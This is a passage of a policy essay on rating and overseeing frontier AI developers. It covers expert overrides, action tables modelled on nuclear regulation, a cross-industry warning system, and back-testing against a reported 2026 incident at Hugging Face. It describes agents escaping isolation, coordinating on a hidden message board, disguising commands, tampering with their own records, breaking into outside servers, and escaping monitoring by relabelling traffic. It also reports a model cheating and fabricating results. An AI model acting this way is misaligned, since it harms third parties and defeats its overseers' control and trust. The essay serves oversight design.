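4. **The rating moves by one step at most.** The panel can change high to moderate, but not high to low.
5. **An independent reviewer approves the change.** The reviewer has no financial tie to the developer, took no part in its earlier ratings and can block the override.
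6. **The panel makes a dated prediction.** This lets the assessor score the override later, whether or not a stress event occurs.

The one-step limit applies only to what the panel adds by judgement. The assessor recomputes the signal after a serious incident, so the limit would not hold a low signal at moderate if agents had just broken into another company, when moderate would clearly be too low.

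The reviewer needs real power, so an assessor should not be allowed to change the override rule during a round. In 2010, IMF reviewers who doubted Greece's planned policies refused to confirm that its debt was sustainable with high probability. Erce recounts that the IMF then changed the criterion so that it could lend anyway.

Lowering a warning should require stronger evidence than raising one. In the earlier example, a warning raised the chance of a stress event to 17.6%. If one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance is above about 2%. To lower the chance from 17.6% to 2%, the panel would need evidence about 11 times as likely to appear when no event is coming as when one is. Few reassuring facts are that strong, so it makes sense for an upward override to take effect immediately while the reviewer checks it, and for a downward one to wait for approval.

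Every override should expire at the next round. If the panel keeps making the same override, the assessor should add the fact that prompted it to the indicators at the next annual revision. Scoring overrides isn't expensive. Grove and Meehl note that a clinic can check its predictions by having someone count the hits and misses, and an assessor could do the same.

### Two requests about Developer C

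Developer C's medium-horizon signal is high. The assessor expects a dangerous model in eight months. The company plans to finish the matching safeguard in six, but its past safeguards took 1.5 times as long as planned, so the assessor assumes this one will take nine. The safety margin is therefore minus one month.

The company asks the panel to lower the signal to moderate. It says the safeguard will be on time, with a margin of plus two months, because it has assigned its best engineers to the project. It provides a new schedule and a letter from its head of security, but no finished component and no outside test.

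The panel should refuse. The company presumably believed its earlier schedules too, and the 1.5 is there to correct for that. A promise is also weak evidence because a developer in trouble has a strong incentive to make one. Suppose 90% of developers with no stress event ahead would make this promise, and 60% of those with one ahead would too. The promise would then lower a 17.6% chance of a stress event to about 12.5%, still far above 2%.

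The panel's written answer could be short: "The signal remains high. We will recalculate the margin if outside testers fail to defeat a working version of the safeguard." If the company delivers such a version early, the indicator will improve and the company won't need an override. The assessor should also record and score the refusal, judging the panel too sceptical if the safeguard passes its outside test within six months.

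The other request concerns the short horizon, where the signal is moderate. An engineer tells the assessor in confidence that night-shift reviewers close serious alerts without reading them to meet the 30-minute target. The engineer could be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the assessor checks the logs. Reviewers closed 910 of that quarter's 1,000 serious alerts within 30 minutes, but they closed 150 of those in batches, within seconds. A second employee, from another team, confirms the practice.

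Without those 150 alerts, timely review falls from 91% to 76%, which moves that indicator from moderate to high. But the signal stays moderate because the fixed rule takes the middle of the three short-horizon levels, which are now high for timely review, moderate for monitoring coverage and low for near misses.

The panel has a good reason to raise the signal to high. The company recorded no near misses, but it could have overlooked some in alerts that nobody read, so the one reassuring indicator is no longer reliable. The logs and the second employee support the engineer's account. The change is one step, and the reviewer approves it. The panel predicts that a full check of the quarter's alerts, due within 30 days, will find at least 100 that nobody read.

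Developer C's overall rating was already high because of its safety margin, so it doesn't change, but the short-term level in the published breakdown rises from moderate to high. The company now has a problem to fix this week as well as a safeguard to finish within eight months.

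## What a rating should trigger, for one developer and for the sector

Developer C now has a high rating on two of its three horizons, but the rating alone does not reduce the risk, because the company could carry on as before. Someone has to settle in advance what a high rating obliges the developer to do, who checks that the developer does it, and whether other developers hear about the problem.

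### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 showed that recording a weakness achieves little unless someone acts on it. The bank served technology start-ups and had quadrupled in size in a few years. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, it had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks.

Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* lists other signs of trouble. Uninsured deposits made up 94% of the bank's total, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money early. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. It had given up its hedges against rising rates, and it had no chief risk officer for most of its final year.

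In July 2022 Silicon Valley Bank fell short of the cash buffer required by its own stress test. Supervisors took no action, and may have accepted the managers' argument that the shortfall was only "operational". When the bank's risk models gave bad results, it changed the models' assumptions, and supervisors were slow to respond. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after.

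Part of the problem was that supervisors concentrated on how the bank managed its cash and paid too little attention to how much it had. The published documents give no sign that they understood how badly rising interest rates could hurt the bank. A fixed response can't help with a danger nobody has noticed. But supervisors did eventually record weaknesses in the bank's cash management, and nothing forced them to act on these by a set date.

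Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, doubts that better leadership would be enough. Senior officials can't easily monitor what supervisors do inside a bank, and their attempts to standardise the work may discourage the judgement that makes it useful. He also warns against reading too much into one failure, because the public rarely hears about the banks that supervisors saved, and hindsight makes reasonable decisions look foolish. The case is therefore good evidence that supervisors can know about a problem and still not act, but it tells us little about how often this happens.

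### How the nuclear regulator fixes its responses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its inspectors less discretion. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, plant operators report performance indicators every quarter and inspectors add their own findings. Each result gets a colour, from green (least serious) through white and yellow to red (most serious).

Fixed thresholds determine an indicator's colour. If a reactor has more than 3 unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, the indicator for shutdowns turns white. Above 6 it turns yellow, and above 25 it turns red. For many inspection findings, NRC staff estimate how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The finding is green if the increase is below one in a million and red if it is above one in 10,000.

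The Action Matrix then links the colours to a response. This is a simplified version:

| Results | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| All green | Normal inspections, while the operator fixes its own problems |
| One or two white | An extra inspection of whether the operator found the cause |
| One yellow, or three white in the same area | A broader inspection that looks for related problems |
| One red, several yellow, or a long-lasting decline | A team inspects the whole plant, and the NRC considers formal orders |
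| Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

Staff need approval from the agency's most senior manager to depart from the matrix. This makes it harder to put off action as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did, because an inspector who has established a yellow finding doesn't have to argue separately for acting on it.

An operator who wants to avoid an inspection will dispute the risk estimate behind the colour rating. The process also depends on indicators that can miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, even though the plant's results had all been green.

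Fixed triggers can also delay action. In its review of the 2023 bank failures, which Tarullo quotes, the Basel Committee of international bank regulators warned that rules can discourage supervisors from stepping in until a formal trigger is met, when it may be too late. The matrix should therefore set the minimum an assessor must do and leave the assessor free to act earlier.

Two features of nuclear supervision don't carry over to AI. Engineers have models of how a reactor fails, so they can estimate a one-in-a-million change in risk, while AI assessors would have to use cruder grades, such as how many barriers an agent got through. The NRC can also stop a plant from operating, but an assessor with voluntary access has no such power, so the developer would have to agree in writing, before the first round, to the responses each rating would trigger.

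### An action table for Developer C

For an AI developer, the response should depend on the horizon as well as the level. More monitoring staff won't finish a missing safeguard, and a delay to next year's model won't stop an agent that escapes tonight. A simple table might look like this:

| Horizon | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The developer repairs the weak safeguard within 30 days and the assessor retests it | The developer restricts the affected agents within 24 hours, until the retest |
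| Medium | The developer submits a dated plan and the assessor checks it monthly | The developer keeps the new model out of internal use until the safety margin is at least one month |
| Long | The board replies to the assessor in writing | The board replies in public |

Developer C's short-horizon rating is high because its night-shift reviewers closed alerts without reading them. Within a day, the company would have to cut internet access for agents that run at night, and keep it off until it has enough reviewers. Its medium-horizon rating is high because its safety margin is minus one month. To reach plus one month, it would have to postpone internal use of the new model by two months or finish the safeguard sooner. It could keep training and testing the model in isolation.

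The table doesn't include a full pause in training. In the earlier example, a single warning justified $2 million of extra monitoring but not a $20 million pause. Most warnings will be false, so the automatic responses have to be cheap enough to repeat. A full pause makes more sense after a confirmed break-in or a second, independent warning.

The assessor, not the developer, should decide when a restriction ends, and should lift it after testing the repair. If the assessor takes more than ten working days, an independent reviewer should decide, so that a slow assessor can't hold up the developer indefinitely.

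OpenAI's emergency stop for research models works in a similar way. In *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, The Insider reports that the software running a model must get approval from the company's Control Room before the model returns an answer. A monitoring model can trigger a stop. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop working until it recovers. An assessor could apply the same principle to the action table, so that restrictions stay in place if the developer sends its data late.

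### From the finder to someone who can act

A response at one company does nothing for others with the same weakness. Mehta proposes a warning system in two layers for models that developers use internally across the industry. The reporting layer adapts an early-warning proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, and a finding passes through three roles:

1. **The finder** discovers a problem and submits a standard report. Finders include the developer's own testers, contractors, independent researchers and government evaluators. They report dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and failures of alignment such as hidden backdoors.
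2. **The coordinator**, a government clearing house, judges how serious the report is and whether other developers have had similar problems. It then sends the report to the right group of defenders.
3. **The defenders** carry out a response they prepared earlier, such as isolating a network or revoking access. Separate groups handle hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. In the most extreme cases they escalate to the US National Security Council.

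In March 2026, METR found that an agent at Anthropic could escape monitoring by relabelling its traffic. Under Mehta's system, METR would have reported this to the coordinator, and the loss-of-control group could have asked every other developer to check for the same flaw that week.

The main danger in this layer is abuse by the coordinator. Mehta acknowledges that a government could use safety reports to spy on developers, demand backdoors or punish companies that fall out of favour. The proposed remedies include legal limits on how officials use the data, a ban on collecting model weights or user data, court review, and a date on which the system expires unless legislators renew it. Mehta accepts that these only reduce the risk. They still seem worth adopting from the start, since a later government could inherit a voluntary system and make it compulsory.

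### Safety buffers

The other layer sets how much protection a developer must have. Riskier models would need more testing and tighter controls, much as riskier loans require a bank to hold more capital. The measure of possible damage introduced earlier, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), has this formula:

**ECAR = C × A × R**

*C* is training compute, *A* is autonomy and *R* is reach, meaning how many systems and users the model could affect. The most autonomous system in the industry scores 1 for *A*, and the most widely used scores 1 for *R*. A completely isolated model would otherwise score 0 for reach, so Mehta sets a small minimum reach score for highly capable models.

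Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), the weighted count of testing hours described earlier, also take account of the testers' independence:

**CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)**

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks. A low score means the model often stops behaving safely in those conditions.

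Mehta gives the example of an invented Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside one company. It has broad access to tools and can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. Its training used 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls in that tier because of the company's incomplete disclosure.

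The red-team hours look impressive until the weights reduce them:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X has 588 weighted hours and an ARS of 0.62, both below the strictest tier's thresholds of 1,000 and 0.75. The company must therefore stop the model from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, restrict its network access, add no users or tools, and submit to an independent evaluation.

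Model X needs 412 more weighted hours. The company's own team would have to work another 1,373 hours to supply them, while the safety institute would need only 412 if it had full access. This gives the company a good reason to give outside testers access. However, CRTH counts hours regardless of what the testers find. If the institute found serious flaws during its 412 hours, CRTH would still reach the required level, even though the evidence about the model had become less favorable. The ARS might fall, but only if its tests covered those flaws.

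A less obvious weakness of ECAR is that it scores autonomy and reach relative to the rest of the industry. Suppose a rival deploys a much more autonomous agent, which lowers the upper estimate of Model X's autonomy from 0.85 to 0.60. Model X's ECAR falls to 4.5 × 10²⁵ and it leaves the strictest tier, although it hasn't changed and the industry has become more dangerous. Scoring against a fixed description of autonomy would avoid this, and the coordinator could add higher scores as new kinds of agent appear.

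### Signals from several developers at once

Some dangers are hard to see at any single company. Mehta's Capability Surge Index tracks how fast the combined ECAR of the most important developers is growing. It also uses two faster measures: how many models have crossed thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how quickly agent benchmark scores are rising.

Suppose combined ECAR usually grows by 10% a quarter, then grows by 30% in one quarter. The coordinator would have to explain publicly whether it was tightening requirements, for instance from 1,000 weighted red-team hours to 1,300. Requirements would relax again in calmer periods, which Mehta thinks would help the system survive changes of government. Relaxing them seems harder to justify for AI than for banking, because slower progress doesn't make existing models less capable.

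The index also has the same weakness as ECAR. The most autonomous system always scores 1, so a jump in its autonomy wouldn't raise its ECAR. The coordinator should therefore rely mainly on the two faster measures.

The other sector-level signal is the same weakness appearing at two or more developers. Mehta's examples are a single safeguard bypass that works at several developers, and several developers crossing a dangerous threshold in the same period. Developers share cloud providers, software tools, training data, tests and staff, so the same flaw can easily exist at many of them.

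Two or more of the six developers would rarely show a particular weakness in the same quarter by coincidence. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing it, this would happen only about 3% of the time. In practice, news of one case makes everyone else look for it, so a second case doesn't prove a common cause. Asking the other four developers to check is still worthwhile because it takes little effort.

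Such a signal would have helped during the break-ins of summer 2026. After the first break-in became known, a coordinator could have asked every developer to search its old test logs.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

Mehta identifies three ways AI differs from banking. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor can check one figure against the others, but no such accounting identity exists for an AI model's capabilities. Investors and trading partners constantly reassess how risky a bank is, while AI developers face no market price for the risk they create. A central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody can do anything equivalent once a dangerous model has spread.

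Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 slightly weakens the point about prices. But its shareholders would bear only the company's own losses, so the share price would leave out most of the harm to everyone else.

The lack of a rescuer of last resort matters most, because preventive measures then have to work the first time. This strengthens the case for acting early but does not show that Mehta's measures are the right ones. The paper reports no experiments, and its thresholds are only illustrative. Mehta concedes that the system could give false assurance if it borrows the ratios and tiers of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work.

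Mehta proposes testing the system with exercises in which one team simulates an attack, such as an insider stealing a model, and another responds. Comparing response times with and without the system would be a good start. The reporting layer seems ready for such a trial, but the buffer formulas need better definitions before anyone attaches consequences to them.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed their own work several times, which gives some evidence of how developers respond to warnings.

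| What slowed or stopped | Trigger | Known rule set beforehand | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, July | The Hugging Face break-in | None | OpenAI cleared each type of work separately |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, two weeks in the summer | The same break-in | None | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring |
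| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | The same break-in | None | OpenAI judged that it had enough evidence from smaller runs |
| Development of OpenAI's Astra, from 7 August | Possible critical hacking capabilities | OpenAI's framework | Stronger safeguards, before a limited release in September |
| Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models, September | A model in training reached the internet | None | A security overhaul, with training resumed on 1 October |
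| Anthropic's initial training of its next model, November to January | No incident, according to Anthropic | None | Due to end in January if Anthropic is satisfied |

The companies made all these decisions themselves. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

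Astra is the clearest case of a rule working. OpenAI followed its *Preparedness Framework*'s rule for Critical models as soon as it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed 25 days later that the model had reached it (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Waiting for confirmation would have meant going without the rule's protections for those 25 days.

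The framework still leaves the company to judge which safeguards are sufficient, and the rule may change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising the framework that same month. The revision could make the rule stricter, but an assessor should compare the two versions clause by clause.

The pauses after the Hugging Face break-in had vaguer criteria for ending. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as aiming to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with its largest run. OpenAI gave no figure or test that outsiders could use to tell when it had enough evidence. Within a month of that run's restart, another model had got onto the internet.

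The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before OpenAI restarted training in October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. An assessor should require this kind of attack before any restart, and watch it or repeat it. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks after it happened. METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile found other flaws in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the company's repairs.

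Anthropic's delay is different because no incident prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised a delay of at least six weeks, and longer if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. Acting before an incident is better than acting after one, but nobody else can check whether Amodei is "satisfied", so Anthropic should publish the tests it intends to pass. A six-week delay would raise Developer C's safety margin from minus one month to plus half a month, still short of the one month the action table requires.

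### Shared limits

A company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI made the same complaint about its September pause when it proposed industry-wide limits on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before building a model beyond an agreed level of capability. The first threshold would focus on whether the developer can reliably monitor the model.

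OpenAI suggests judging capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Greek technology site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. A neutral tester could solve some of these problems by running every model on the same secret text, but would still need other tests for reasoning.

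On the same day, Amodei called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. The two companies therefore agree on the general form of a rule. But OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits, and until someone can enforce them, a developer that objects to a threshold can ignore it.

### Whether to publish the rating

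The NRC publishes its colour ratings and each plant's place in the Action Matrix, while US bank supervisors keep their ratings confidential. Publishing ratings puts pressure on a developer to fix its problems and on the assessor to give honest reasons. It also lets outsiders check old ratings against later incidents. Tarullo observes that the public usually sees how supervisors treated a bank only after it fails. Even then, the Federal Reserve's release of its records on Silicon Valley Bank was exceptional.

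The best argument for confidentiality is that people speak more freely in private. *Clinical supervision* (Woods, 2026) compares a bank supervisor to a doctor, whose patients must feel able to mention a symptom before it becomes serious. But Woods, who headed the UK's bank regulator, shares the worry that supervisors can be captured by the firms they oversee, so it would be unwise to keep everything confidential for the sake of trust.

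Suppose a developer's staff voluntarily report ten serious problems a quarter under a confidential system, and the company fixes half of them. If publication raised that share to 80%, the company would fix more problems than before unless staff reported fewer than about six. No one knows how AI developers would react, so an assessor who starts to publish should track how many problems staff report voluntarily.

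Bank supervisors also keep ratings secret because a poor one could start a run on the bank. This reason is much weaker for AI developers, which have no depositors. Investors might sell, but Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. One day's trading proves little about the delay itself, but it suggests that investors don't always react badly to caution.

Attackers are a more serious concern, because a detailed description of a weak safeguard could help them or a misaligned model get round it. The assessor should therefore publish the rating on a fixed date but withhold technical details until the developer has repaired the flaw, for up to perhaps 90 days. The names of staff who raise concerns should stay confidential permanently. A developer should also face no penalty for reporting its own problem, only for failing to fix it on time, so that developers have less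 reason to hide problems.

For Developer C, the public entry could read: "High. Reviewers closed serious alerts without reading them, and a safeguard will be late. The company has restricted some agents and postponed internal use of its next model." The assessor would not name the shift responsible until the company had hired more reviewers, and would never identify the engineer.

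## Testing whether the warnings work

Once an assessor has published ratings like Developer C's for several years, anyone can compare them with what happened. A back-test is quicker. It applies the warning rule to past data and checks whether the rule would have warned of events that have already occurred. Back-tests take little work, but they make a warning system look better than it is unless the tester strictly limits the rule to data that was available at the time.

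### What makes a back-test fair

The tester should use only information that was available on the date of the imagined warning. Economists face the same problem because statistical offices revise their figures for years. With AI developers, the gap between what had happened and what outsiders could know is larger, since a company may disclose an incident months after it happened. Each warning sign therefore needs two dates, one for when it happened and one for when the assessor could have learned of it.

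Each outcome also needs two dates, when it happened and when it was discovered. Anthropic didn't notice at first that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. A tester who scored Anthropic's ratings before the discovery would have counted the lack of a warning as correct, when it was actually a miss.

The tester also has to keep some events out of the calibration. If the same break-in helps to set a threshold and then to test it, the threshold will look good. Holding back whole periods is better than holding back individual events. The break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came to light in the same summer, so the third would be an unfairly easy test for a rule calibrated on the other two.

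To score a rating, the tester needs a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score:

**Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. In this invented example, two assessors each make 40 quarterly forecasts, and one stress event occurs.

| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 2.5% every time | 20% in 5 cases, 1% in the other 35 |
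| Score if the event follows one of B's 20% forecasts | 0.0244 | 0.0201 |
| Score if the event follows one of B's 1% forecasts | 0.0244 | 0.0296 |

Assessor A ignores the evidence and always gives the average rate, which makes A a useful baseline. B beats A by 18% in one case and loses by 21% in the other, so which assessor looks better depends on a single event.

Lead time needs a separate score. A warning should count as useful only if it arrives before the response would have to start. Two weeks is enough time to cut off some agents' internet access, but not to build a new monitor. Very early warnings are also suspect, because an assessor who rates a developer high-risk for long enough will probably be right eventually.

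### The record in finance

In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested how much warning of the 1997 Asian crisis three models proposed before it would have given someone using them in late 1996. Two gave no useful forecasts. The third was the signals method of Kaminsky and colleagues, which Berg and Pattillo fitted to data up to April 1995 and then used to make forecasts for the next 20 months. A crisis followed within two years of about 37% of its alarms, compared with about 27% of all cases tested. This was better than guessing, but nearly two in three alarms were false.

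Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, set an easier test and got a more discouraging result. They examined more than 60 suspected causes of the crisis across 107 countries, including financial regulation, foreign reserves, and rises in house and share prices, all measured in 2006 or earlier. They measured how badly each country suffered from the changes in its output, share prices, credit rating and exchange rate. The test was easier because their model didn't have to predict when the crisis would come, and they could fit it to the known outcomes. Even so, they couldn't link most of the suspected causes to how badly countries suffered.

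Their result covers one unusual crisis, and they left out the ways trouble spreads between countries. The result doesn't show that the same indicators would fail before an ordinary domestic banking crisis.

Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic in *Predictable Financial Crises*. Across 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, they found that when credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years, a financial crisis began within the next three years about 40% of the time, compared with about 7% in normal times. These main figures describe the whole period, so they are weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance. But a sixfold difference is large enough to be useful, even though most of the booms didn't end in a crisis within three years.

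Experience in finance therefore suggests that indicators measuring a slow build-up of risk may work, and that models tuned to the last crisis are much less likely to. Assessors of AI developers have far fewer past events to learn from, so they should expect to do worse at first.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented AI incident for back-testing warning indicators is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that asks agents to exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model trained for persistence and for working with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, played a smaller part.

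Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis.

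Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

### When each warning sign became visible

The table lists the main warning signs before 11 July.

| Warning sign | When it happened | When OpenAI's staff noticed | When outsiders could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR documents 44 cases of agents at several companies acting against users' intentions | By May | By May | May |
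| Agents in training start leaving notes for one another | 12 May | Around 26 May | 5 August |
| Agents in training get onto the internet without permission | 26 May | Around 26 May | August |
| Agents access an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unclear | September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats unusually often in METR's tests | By 26 June | By 26 June | 26 June |
| Agents gain administrator rights over an internal software service | 26 June | 5 July | August |
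| A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network, and staff let the test continue | 27 June | 27 June | 26 August |
| The software service fails, and staff find that agents had taken it over | 4 July | 5 July | August |
| A model built for long tasks misbehaves in new ways during internal use | Before 20 July | Before 20 July | 20 July |

Only two of these nine signs were public by 30 June. The 27 June alert took 60 days to become public, and the message board took 85. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first disclosed the board in its talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, more than three weeks after the attack began.

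The long-running model's misbehaviour came out sooner, but still nine days too late to help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company saw failures its existing tests had missed, paused access to the model, and restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

Most of the dates for May and June come from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read date from 7 July or later. Several OpenAI researchers gave some independent support for the May dates by telling Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least that month.

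### What an assessor could have rated on 30 June

An assessor with only public information could reasonably have chosen "moderate". METR had warned in May that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in the model's system card.

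Other signs were reassuring. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 didn't reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, none of the 44 cases involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence, so METR thought routine monitoring could catch them all if companies applied it. But an outsider had no way to assess the unreleased model that would do most of the damage.

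An assessor inside OpenAI could have done much better, depending on whom they asked. In May, one team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The staff who investigated the 27 June alert had traced it to agents using the board and moving through the network. But OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the board was. Interviews with those leaders alone might have revealed very little, while a few conversations with researchers would probably have brought up the board. This is a strong reason to let assessors talk freely with staff.

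The mechanical signal might not have reached high even with this access. Staff had reviewed the 27 June alert, so the measure of timely review could have counted it as a success. Monitoring coverage of internal coding traffic was also excellent, but these agents were in training and evaluation runs. An expert panel should have overridden the signal and raised the rating to high, because agents had escaped their network restrictions in May and were probing the network a month later, and the company had allowed the test to continue.

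If the stress event is any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, with no minimum severity, the first one arguably happened on 26 May, when agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this incident was connected to the July attack. Under this definition, a warning on 30 June would have come too late. The access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, raises the same question about severity.

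A high rating on 30 June would have given 11 days' notice of the July attack. That was enough time to stop the evaluation or cut the agents off from the shared software service, but it may not have been enough for a lasting repair. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. A restriction would have helped only if it had stayed in place until an independent tester had tried and failed to break the repaired service.

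### Why hindsight makes this look easy

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That seems right, but the signals are much easier to pick out now that we know about the attack. The table contains only signs that seem relevant to it and leaves out all the other alerts that OpenAI's staff investigated that spring, most of which presumably led to nothing.

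A fair test must also count those other alerts. If agents got onto the internet without permission 50 times in a year and a serious break-in followed once, only 2% of the warnings would have been correct. The sign might still justify a response that takes little effort, but it would be much less reliable than the single dramatic case in May suggests.

Even people who knew about the attack misunderstood it at first. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she got wrong when she began investigating it. She thought a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. She didn't expect them to work for one another's benefit or tamper with their own records, yet about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had disguised. An assessor in June couldn't have been expected to predict all this, but only needed to notice that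 the agents' isolation had failed.

Some of the evidence existed in June only as raw data. After the attack, OpenAI reread the reasoning its models had produced during training and found that one model had increasingly probed out-of-bounds parts of its environment and had sometimes been rewarded for it. A back-test should include this trend only if the assessor's procedure in June would have required someone to measure it.

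OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it revised and expanded that monitoring in response to this attack, so the attack isn't a fair test of it. A better test would use another company's incidents that OpenAI's engineers hadn't studied.

Assessors could limit hindsight by working from packs of documents, each containing only what was available on a certain date. Most packs should come from quarters in which nothing serious happened, and the assessors should rate every pack before learning any outcomes. Removing company names wouldn't disguise a case as famous as Hugging Face, so the method will work better for obscure incidents. A language model whose training data end before July 2026 could also rate the packs, although someone would first have to check that its judgement is sound.

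### Twenty quiet quarters prove little

A run of quarters without a stress event is also weak evidence. Suppose an assessor watches five developers for a year, which gives 20 developer-quarters, and no event occurs. If the true chance of an event is *p* in each quarter and the quarters are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

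**(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%**

A rate of 14% a quarter is about 45% a year, so twenty quiet quarters are consistent with each developer having almost an even chance of a serious event every year. To show that the rate is below the 2.6% a quarter used earlier, an assessor would need about 114 quiet developer-quarters, which would take nearly five years with six developers.

The first few successful warnings are also weak evidence that the system works. A system that warned at random in half of all quarters would have about a 12% chance of catching all of the first three events.

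In reality the evidence is weaker still, because developers that share software, cloud services and staff don't face independent risks. A standard correction gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

**Effective number = number of observations ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)**

With five developers in each quarter and a correlation of 0.5 between them, 20 observations provide only about as much information as seven independent ones. The highest plausible rate then rises from 14% to about 36% a quarter.

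The risk also changes with each model. A developer could run cautious models safely for two years and then train one that is far more persistent and better at cooperating, as OpenAI did with its research model. Those two years would be evidence that the company's staff and systems could handle the old models, but much weaker evidence that they could handle the new one. An assessor who pools all the quarters should therefore also report the record since the last major model change, even if it covers only one or two quarters.

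### What can be tested sooner

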